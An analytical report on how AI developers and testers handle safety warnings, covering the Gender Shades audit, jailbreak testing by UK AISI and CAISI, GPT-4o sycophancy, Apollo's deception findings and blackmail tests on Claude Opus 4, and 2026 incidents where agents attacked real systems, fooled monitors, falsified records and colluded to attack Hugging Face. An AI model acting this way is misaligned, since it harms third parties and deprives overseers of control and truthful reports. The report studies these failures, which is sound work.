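Another reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it provided a unique safety signal and that removing it would leave a major gap. OpenAI did not publish its rule for turning test results into a rating, so readers can't tell whether keeping the test was cautious or lenient. Keeping it was cautious if a good result on any one test can raise the rating. But if a model has to beat experts on every test to count as High, keeping it was lenient, because a test that models keep failing holds the rating down. Dropping ProtocolQA might have changed nothing, because the models also fell below the expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench.

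OpenAI's best argument was against the remaining request, which was to test how much an open model adds for an attacker who already has closed ones. In this test, the attacker would turn to the open model only when a closed one refused to answer. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused the questions in its biology tests, most of which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, so the comparison would reveal little. Anyone with access to those models and questions can check how often the models refuse. OpenAI admitted one exception, a set of long questions about making biological threats, which models often refused. It could have run the comparison on that set alone, which was also the closest to real misuse.

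### Gender Shades and its follow-up

An older audit, *Gender Shades*, shows what can happen when testers name companies and then repeat the test. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru examined commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of members of parliament, chosen to balance gender and skin tone better than earlier collections did. In May 2017, the products of IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++, made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women.

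The researchers sent the companies the paper without company names in December 2017, and the named results became public in February 2018. All three companies released new versions, IBM 66 days after receiving the paper and the other two after about 190 days. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named.

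| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between worst and best group, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
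| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

These figures make it likely that the audit sped up the fixes. In 2018 Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates similar to those of the named companies a year earlier. But nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The researchers also did not choose them at random. They added Amazon because it was promoting its software to police forces, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. The named companies also received private notice, faced press coverage and competed with one another, so the study can't isolate the effect of naming them.

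*Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon also released an updated product after an audit named the company, and that Amazon and Microsoft then had some of the smallest gaps in gender classification.

IBM's fix shows why the original testers should do the retest. IBM ran its own version of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence, while the auditors counted every answer. This change in method made the remaining problem look about five times smaller, though a company may have a sensible reason to ignore uncertain answers.

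The success was narrow. *Saving Face* found that companies did best on the task that auditors had publicly tested, and suggests that audits may encourage companies to fix only what the auditors measure. Gender classification is a small part of facial recognition. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms, many of them on the more consequential task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. A good result on one task therefore proves little about another, though NIST's results don't show that the companies in *Gender Shades* ignored face matching.

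A fix can also cause new harm. To address the audit's findings, IBM built a more diverse collection of faces from Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to this use. Better accuracy also could not settle whether police should use facial recognition. In June 2020, after widespread protests for racial equality, IBM left the market, Amazon paused police use for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology.

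### Government testers in 2025

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test models under voluntary agreements with developers. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described what the institutes had found and what the companies had changed.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that in July CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. After further analysis, it combined the flaws into an attack that worked about half the time and could have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

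OpenAI responded quickly to a serious finding but did not mention a retest. Because CAISI had already underestimated these flaws once, it would have been worth having the same team try to bypass the fix. If the team did test it, OpenAI could easily have published the result.

OpenAI's work with UK AISI on preventing biological misuse included retesting. From May, UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, and UK AISI attacked them again. The teams met roughly once a week, and UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded with changes to its product, its enforcement and the training of its monitoring software. According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the full system substantially stronger by the end. Universal jailbreaks still existed, but finding one took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably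 have banned a real attacker before they found it. OpenAI had switched off its bans for these tests and given the testers information that attackers lack.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar exchange. The institutes tested several versions of the classifiers that Anthropic uses to detect jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured the whole safeguard system, because a patch for that attack alone would have left related ones open. It kept giving the testers its latest versions, but it published no success rates from before and after the changes, so readers can't tell how well the changes worked.

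The institutes published little about these repairs. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives no findings of its own and refers readers to the companies' posts. NIST, which houses CAISI, credits the work with "concrete security improvements" and also points to those posts. Both institutes endorsed the collaboration, but only the companies wrote detailed accounts of whether they had fixed the problems.

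UK AISI's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives broader evidence that safeguards were improving. It compares two models released six months apart and finds that experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time rose from minutes to several hours. UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, it attributed differences between systems mainly to how much effort and money companies had spent on their defences. This supports the view that the work of 2025 was worthwhile, but a comparison of two models can't show whether any particular repair held.

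Tests of hacking safeguards in 2026 were less encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing so far, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. These results don't contradict the 2025 results on biology, because they cover a different subject and newer models. They suggest that OpenAI was still blocking individual attacks faster than it was removing their common cause.

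According to the same system card, the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search succeeded in 10% of hacking tasks at first and in none when retested after further changes. That is good evidence that OpenAI had stopped this attack, but it doesn't show whether the changes would stop others.

OpenAI has since reported progress against a wider range of attacks. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on the company's offline tests and on internal and external attempts to break it. On OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran regression tests, which repeat old attacks on a new model to check that earlier faults have not returned. These tests can't find the new but similar jailbreaks that UK AISI expected, so outside testers still have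 to look for those.

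## Deciding on release while a warning is unresolved

A developer often has to decide what to do with a model while testers are still arguing over a warning or engineers are still working on a fix. It can release the model anyway, delay it, restrict it or stop. Restricting a model means releasing it on conditions, such as limiting it to a short list of approved customers or adding software that blocks dangerous requests. Stopping means abandoning the model or the training run that was producing it. Developers can also combine these options. When OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, it made stronger safeguards a condition of release rather than cancelling the model.

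Developers face the same choice long before release. METR points out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that tests before release do not catch a model that misbehaves in training or while the company's own staff are using it. METR argues that developers of powerful AI, like laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, need strong security from the start.

### The burden of proof

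When the evidence is mixed, the burden of proof decides whether a model is released, though it makes little difference when the evidence is clear. Under a rule of "release unless shown unsafe", the developer releases the model unless someone can demonstrate a serious problem. Under a rule of "hold unless shown safe", the developer holds it until someone can demonstrate that the problem is absent or small enough.

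Suppose a developer will accept a model that endorses a user's harmful plan in at most 3% of test conversations. Testers run 200 conversations and see the fault in four of them, or 2%. With so few conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 5%, so the testers cannot tell whether the model meets the 3% limit.

| Plausible range for the true rate | Release unless shown unsafe | Hold unless shown safe |
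|---|---|---|
| Entirely below 3% | Release | Release |
| Partly above and partly below 3% | Release | Hold |
| Entirely above 3% | Hold | Hold |

If the fault kept appearing in 2% of conversations, the testers would need about 1,200 of them to bring the whole range below 3%. Only a developer under "hold unless shown safe" has much reason to run the extra thousand. Under the other rule, a company that tests little will find few faults and may release the model. The weakness of the stricter rule is that anyone who dislikes a model can keep raising doubts, and no test removes all of them. People under pressure can also switch from one rule to the other without admitting it, as managers did before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

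It makes sense for a developer to demand more proof of safety where the harm would be very large or impossible to undo. OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework not to deploy a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Anthropic went further in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections as a precaution. According to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but couldn't rule this out. It had ruled it out for the less capable Sonnet 4, which it released without the stricter protections.

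### The GPT-4o update

Changes to a chatbot's personality got much less scrutiny. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, passed review in April 2025 although some expert testers were uneasy. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

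OpenAI's reinforcement learning scores the model's answers with a set of reward signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals can measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tried it alone, but the company initially assessed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The thumbs data probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

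Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automatic tests on stored questions, had in-house experts talk to the model, checked it for safety, and gave it to a small number of users. The safety checks could block a launch, but they mostly covered deliberate misuse. The automatic test results were generally good, and the trial users seemed to like the update. None of the tests measured sycophancy, though staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some of the experts reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and others were more concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly named flattery as the problem.

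The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had trained the model to win. A good score could not show whether users approved of the model because it was useful or because it flattered them.

OpenAI then had to decide whether subjective impressions alone were enough reason to withhold an update with good results. It launched the update and has since called that decision wrong. By its own account, it had considered the testers' unease and overridden it for a specific reason, which is closer to a reasoned rejection than to a dismissal. Someone could also have checked that reason before the launch. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former technology officials of US agencies, lists two public sets of questions for measuring sycophancy.

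OpenAI began rolling out the ChatGPT update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By then, according to a Georgetown Law brief, users had reported that ChatGPT praised a decision to stop taking medication and told one person they were a divine messenger. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The brief also describes people whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged, including a man who later died after charging at police with a knife, but it does not attribute these cases to the April update.

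### OpenAI's promise to block launches

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat issues such as hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do this based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions alone, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its reviews, give experts' impressions more weight, and offer some updates to volunteers first.

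Outsiders could not check these promises at first. In July 2025, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only broad summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. The brief left open, among other questions, who had authorised the April launch and what standard the update had to meet. It also cited an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing, though nobody has shown that this affected the GPT-4o review.

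OpenAI's decision on September 28, 2026, to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that the promise has some effect. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing its tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* calls it a cancellation.

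OpenAI did stop a launch over a concern about the model's behaviour. But that kind of behaviour had already led to serious incidents that summer, and OpenAI announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. In the quoted remarks, Jain doesn't explain what the bar was or how far the model fell short of it. The case is weaker evidence that OpenAI would now hold back a popular update because a few experts disliked its tone. Even on weak monitoring, which two employees had raised in emails before the Hugging Face incident, executives reportedly responded by pointing to the release schedule.

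### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In the month after the GPT-4o rollback, Anthropic faced a much more specific warning. It had hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4, and it printed Apollo's summary in the system card. Apollo found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied, and sometimes kept the deception up when questioned. The model's attempts to undermine its developers would probably have failed, and Apollo did not think it capable of catastrophic harm. Even so, Apollo wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally."

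Anthropic largely agreed with the findings, which matched what its own staff had seen, and called the increase over its previous model highly concerning. It attributed most of the problem to the early version obeying harmful system prompts. System prompts are the standing instructions that a business gives a model before customers use it. While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset and made several other changes, since it did not think the omission was the sole cause.

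The changes had a large effect on the model's results in Anthropic's own tests. In a typical test, the model received instructions to run a medical advice app that sold sham treatments. Early versions almost always followed such instructions, while the final version did so about as rarely as older Claude models.

Anthropic also criticised Apollo's method. Most of Apollo's tests included an instruction to pursue a goal "at any cost", none used an ordinary prompt, and some contained implausible company names. These are fair objections to using the results to predict everyday behaviour, but a poor reason not to repeat the tests, because a repeat would have compared the final model with the early one under the same artificial conditions.

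As far as the system card shows, nobody repeated Apollo's tests on the final Opus 4 before its release. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no such results, but believed, based on similar scenarios in its own automated tests, that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. This may well have been right, but some of Anthropic's other results suggest otherwise. In a test set at a fictional company, where the model could avoid replacement only through blackmail, the final Opus 4 tried blackmail more often than earlier models had, and did so in 84% of runs even when the replacement was said to share its values. Anthropic had also started training against one harmful tendency only very late, so it left that tendency largely in place and relied on its own security to contain it.

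Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this itself, and it changed the model substantially. "Partly acted on" seems the right description, because Apollo never got to judge whether the changes had worked. In its answer, Anthropic also addressed only the public release and did not mention whether staff had been using the early version, although Apollo had advised against that too.

Anthropic therefore applied two burdens of proof in the same system card. It restricted the model because it could not rule out the danger from weapons. It also reported concerning behaviour "along many dimensions" on deception, but released the model because it did not believe this amounted to a major new risk. The difference is understandable, as Anthropic had a written threshold for weapons and was assessing deception in this way for the first time. But if it had asked whether it could rule out the danger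 from deception too, a belief based on similar scenarios would probably not have been enough.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

By August 2026, OpenAI was requiring proof of safety before some training could proceed. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped research jobs in which its leading models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. When OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had already taken a two-week training pause, a significant number of jobs were still waiting for more secure systems. It gave priority to safety and alignment research.

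OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment" from smaller ones. It did so because nobody had shown that the run would be safe, even though nobody had shown that it would be dangerous either. It had taken the opposite approach with the GPT-4o update. Some of the new evidence comes from monitoring what models write as they reason, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cautions that this text doesn't always reflect a model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of the problem and had designed its training to reduce it.

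The September pause shows what a safety case can add. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Regulators of other dangerous industries have long used them. OpenAI had one for the training run in which a model reached the internet on September 20. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's report, which lists two assumptions, that the model could not get onto the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but the monitoring did detect the model's access.

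OpenAI stopped the run because one of the stated assumptions had failed. It then ordered a wider halt until it had confirmed the repair and had people attack the system again. It did so even though it considered the incident less severe than earlier ones, according to 吴 (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*. The GPT-4o review had no such list of assumptions. If OpenAI had written down beforehand that user trials would reveal any fault in the model's personality, the experts' unease would have counted against a specific claim that someone had to defend.

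北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided not to restart the affected run. The training had already penalised that kind of behaviour, and OpenAI planned a new run with additional alignment measures. ChatGPT stayed available throughout. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected to have to pause again as other problems came up.

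In guidelines published on September 28, OpenAI argued that structured safety documents "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of ability brings surprises that make them harder to write for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. The proposed requirement is worded as an opinion, and outsiders can't tell how often a run has failed to meet it.

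The November rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* are firmer. OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can also halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. The automatic stop is probably the more important change, because most of the delay in ending the September run presumably came before anyone gave the order.

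Automatic stops only help with faults that software can recognise. People have to raise other concerns, such as an odd tone or a suspicion that a model is behaving well only because it is being watched, in the reviews now held before a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to release. Those reviews need people to carry them out. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, a month earlier. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

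### Staff who think the new models unsafe

On November 24, six days after OpenAI published its new rules, Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their companies' unreleased models were becoming too powerful to use safely. The story drew on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with the internal discussions, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. Some staff accused their managers of putting the AI race ahead of safety. Some researchers were convinced that people could keep control of much more capable models, while others wanted to pause training for now.

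A major worry is that models can recognise a test and behave better during it. A pass is then weak evidence of safety, which undermines both "release unless shown unsafe" and "hold unless shown safe". Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and safe models pass a set of tests 95% of the time. If dangerous models pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 2%. If dangerous models recognise the tests and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 9.5%. Under the first rule, developers would release 90% of these dangerous models. Under the second, these tests could never justify a release.

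How often this happens is hard to measure. In 2025, Anthropic searched 414 test transcripts of Claude Opus 4 and found five in which the model might have been commenting on the artificial situation. But a model can notice a test without mentioning it, and the people Axios interviewed were talking about much stronger models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already answered the general charge after the company's stock market debut. He said Anthropic would not speed up training or release until it was confident enough of safety and human control, and promised not to give in to commercial or political pressure. He had also called for the whole industry to slow down. Executives at both companies, including Sam Altman, defend continued development by citing medical breakthroughs, faster science and the danger of China overtaking the United States. These are serious reasons for developing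 AI, but they don't show that any particular model is ready. Staff could test Amodei's promise if Anthropic stated what evidence would make it confident enough and what evidence would make it stop.

### The case for going ahead

Delay has drawbacks. OpenAI's extra monitoring is expensive, and eWeek expects customers to wait longer for new agents. If a model would help doctors or find security flaws before criminals do, people go without that help for as long as its release is delayed. Many warnings are also vague. Experts who try every new model will often feel that something is slightly off, and a company that stopped each time would release very little.

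Some faults appear only in use. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described giving a few staff access to a model built for long tasks. The staff ran into new kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests had missed, so the company paused their access, built new tests from those failures and improved its safeguards. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards since restoring limited access. This is a good argument for releasing in small steps, but it does little to justify a release to hundreds of millions of people over two days. Even a small group of staff can be too many if the model can do harm outside the company.

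Competition can also discourage a careful developer from waiting, because a less careful rival may take its customers and set the pace. Altman told staff in September 2026 that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with competitors, though agreement could be hard to reach (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Trump opposed any slowdown because the United States was ahead of China. Anthropic did not copy OpenAI's first pause, arguing that its guardrails already prevented the misbehaviour that might call for one (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). By late September, though, 北京商报 was reporting that Anthropic had suspended non-essential training after incidents of its own.

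The argument that a halt would help rivals is strongest when a single company halts for a long time. OpenAI halted briefly twice within three months without any agreement with rivals, and its products stayed on sale. The argument hardly applies to the GPT-4o update, since competitors would have gained little if ChatGPT had kept its old personality for another week.

A short delay to run one more test is often the best answer to a vague warning, and it needs much less justification than a long one. Suppose a faulty update does as much harm as ten weeks of a good update does good, and a week's testing would catch 80% of faults. If there is a 20% chance of a fault, releasing now loses two weeks of benefit on average. Testing first loses one week to waiting and an average of 0.4 weeks to faults the test misses, or 1.4 weeks in all. (This leaves out false alarms and repair time.) On these figures,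 waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 12.5%. The experts' unease about GPT-4o could easily have justified a week's delay on that basis, without proving there was a fault.

A developer that wants to release a model despite a warning should be able to produce evidence to support that decision. The most useful evidence is a test of the specific concern, run on the version to be released, preferably by whoever raised it. Anthropic had no such test for Claude Opus 4. Without one, a developer can release to a small group, provided that it measures more than whether people like the model, decides in advance which results would make it stop, and can withdraw the model quickly. OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update in a day, but a company that publishes a model for download can't recall it, so it needs better evidence before release. A developer that cites its rivals as a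 reason to release should be able to name the rival release it fears and explain how releasing its own model would make that one less harmful.

A tester's sense that a system "feels off" is a reason to look more closely. The tester should help with that search, since they are usually the best person to suggest where to look and what result would resolve the concern. If a fair search over an agreed period finds nothing, the developer can reasonably release the system in small steps while the tester watches the results.

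## Finding out what an incident shows

A developer has to find out what happened in an incident before it can decide what to change. It should stop the activity, preserve the records, notify the people affected and search for similar cases. It then has to explain the cause and have someone independent test the explanation.

These steps can conflict. To warn victims quickly, a company has to publish before it understands the cause, but waiting for a full explanation leaves them exposed. Stopping the activity can make evidence unavailable, for example if staff restrict access to the model so that nobody can rerun it. An early explanation also tends to shape the rest of the response. If a company blames a badly configured test environment, it will look for and repair other badly configured environments, and few people will ask whether the model would behave the same way elsewhere.

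### Anthropic's search for similar cases

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began to look for similar cases two days later. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, staff stopped all cybersecurity evaluations on the day the review began, identified three incidents the next day, and notified the affected organisations three days after that. The two organisations they managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

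All three incidents happened during exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library, and 15 outside systems ran it. An unnamed research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

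The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so about three months passed before anyone noticed. Anthropic explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some risky evaluations as they ran, but afterwards had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did. Sampling is a poor way to catch rare events. The three incidents involved six runs, and a company that reviews a random 5% of its runs has only a 26% chance of picking at least one of six bad ones.

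The July search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other parties' systems after failing to abort its task. Preparing for an outside review therefore improved the investigation before the reviewers started work.

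Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

That result is much stronger than the first, though it depends on Claude recognising misconduct by other versions of Claude. Finding all four known cases again is only a weak check, because a search that catches 80% of such incidents would still find all four 41% of the time.

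### How the first explanation shrank the finding

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test, and alignment means that a model acts as its developers intend. According to Anthropic, Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems it found were part of the exercise. Anthropic contrasted this with OpenAI's models, which had exploited a flaw to escape their test environment. It expressed "cautious optimism" that tighter controls and further alignment work could overcome this type of risk.

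Some facts in the same report did not fit Anthropic's overall explanation, which was that someone had left a connection open. Opus 4.7 had recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, and had kept attacking it. Mythos 5 had noted that publishing its code on the real internet would be "NOT okay", before persuading itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic deserves credit for printing these details and for calling Mythos 5's conduct less than ideal, but its explanation still left out what the incident showed about how its models behave. The July report also mentioned that Opus 4.7 had extracted information from the company, but Anthropic did not disclose until September that the model had deleted records there.

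By August 31, Anthropic attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. On September 9 it withdrew the July explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude had written about them, and that it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents. It now found that the models had pursued their task recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, which it called biased reasoning.

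The evidence came mainly from experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript. Researchers showed each output from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to be real, but during the incident the model had clearly interpreted such evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the real internet, but something about the situation had stopped it from doing so.

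Another experiment tested whether Mythos 5 had attacked because of its false belief that nothing was real. Researchers edited the evidence in front of the model and reran it from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. Stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be from about 11% to 88%. Yet the model went outside the test environment about 45% of the time in either case. If it had attacked only because of the false belief, doubting that belief should have made it attack less often.

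The July explanation was still partly right. When researchers added a line stating explicitly that the target was on the public internet, the model abandoned its original route in every replay, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed. The replays imitate the original conditions imperfectly, and other AI models graded most of the results, so Anthropic trusts the comparisons between conditions more than the exact percentages.

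The replays also changed how Anthropic saw the research model. In July, Anthropic had presented the model's decision to stop its attack as a hopeful sign that more advanced models might behave better. But when researchers reran the incident, the model usually continued the attack, so it had probably stopped the first time by luck.

As far as the published record shows, Anthropic changed its mind because of its own further tests. METR's findings cannot have been the reason, since Anthropic began revising its account in August, while it was still planning METR's review. Anthropic may also have been influenced by knowing that an outsider would read the transcripts, and by UK AISI's August 4 report of similar behaviour by Mythos 5, but it cites neither as a reason.

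### What the new explanation changed

Anthropic responded with better barriers, which is what an operational failure calls for. It introduced software that blocks a model's attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to keep evaluations offline by default, check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, and phrase limits as instructions instead of descriptions. For example, "you should not access the internet" still applies if the connection turns out to be open, when "you do not have internet access" would be false.

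Barriers alone would not deal with biased reasoning. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Another new set of monitors, which examine a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's claims that everything was simulated misled the monitor, much as they had misled the people who wrote the July report. Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour to its pre-release checks. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result is hard to apply to the real world.

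Anthropic has not established why the models reason this way. In August it suspected flawed training tasks, especially those that a model can pass only by cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. That model attacked simulated outside systems and behaved worse than any released model that Anthropic tested in the same simulations. This supports the suspicion, but training a model on 80 bad tasks can't show how much harm the bad tasks in ordinary training did. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no single root cause and that biased reasoning had not become more common during training.

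Anthropic wrote that its automated monitors had earlier flagged some flawed training tasks, but that human reviewers had dismissed the flags as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Nobody has shown that these tasks contributed to the incidents.

The final step, an independent test of the explanation, was unfinished when Anthropic published its September report. METR had agreed to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who could share confidential information. By early December, METR appears not to have published a report on the incidents. The later review by Jurkovic and colleagues and METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic address other questions.

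### Two investigations of one incident

Two separate examinations have already covered the case that AISI reported in August. The institute had given Mythos 5 a similar exercise, but with internet access deliberately enabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs (21%), and its actions affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

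AISI (2026) and Anthropic investigated independently and both published their results on October 23. AISI had designed the test and allowed internet access, so it would look better if the model was at fault, while Anthropic had trained the model and would look better if the test was at fault. Two investigators with opposite interests are less likely to make the same convenient mistake. AISI could also examine the incident independently because it had run the tests itself.

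The two accounts describe the consequences slightly differently. AISI wrote that the incident caused no real-world harm, but a maintainer pestered by fake accounts might consider that a harm. AISI did call the incident serious and has tightened its security and monitoring.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 28, after the attack on Hugging Face, METR called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that METR wanted investigators to ask what "motives" drove a model's misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Ideally, in METR's view, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it.

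The next day, METR agreed with OpenAI to investigate the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had permission to answer seven questions, and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26.

| Question | What the investigators found |
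|---|---|
| Which models took part? | An internal research model (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) |
| What were their instructions? | To complete hacking exercises using one specified flaw; other agents later sent them requests |
| What happened, and in what order? | Agents began using the main unsanctioned message board on July 8 and were attacking Hugging Face by July 11; the attack ended by July 13 |
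| How did the agents reason? | They recognised that the attack was out of bounds, but joined in to help the group cheat |
| Did they conceal their actions? | About 7% falsified parts of their own records, apparently in small trials meant to fool an automatic scorer |
| Did they collaborate? | Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |
| Did the exercise itself contribute? | Yes; many tasks were impossible, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat |

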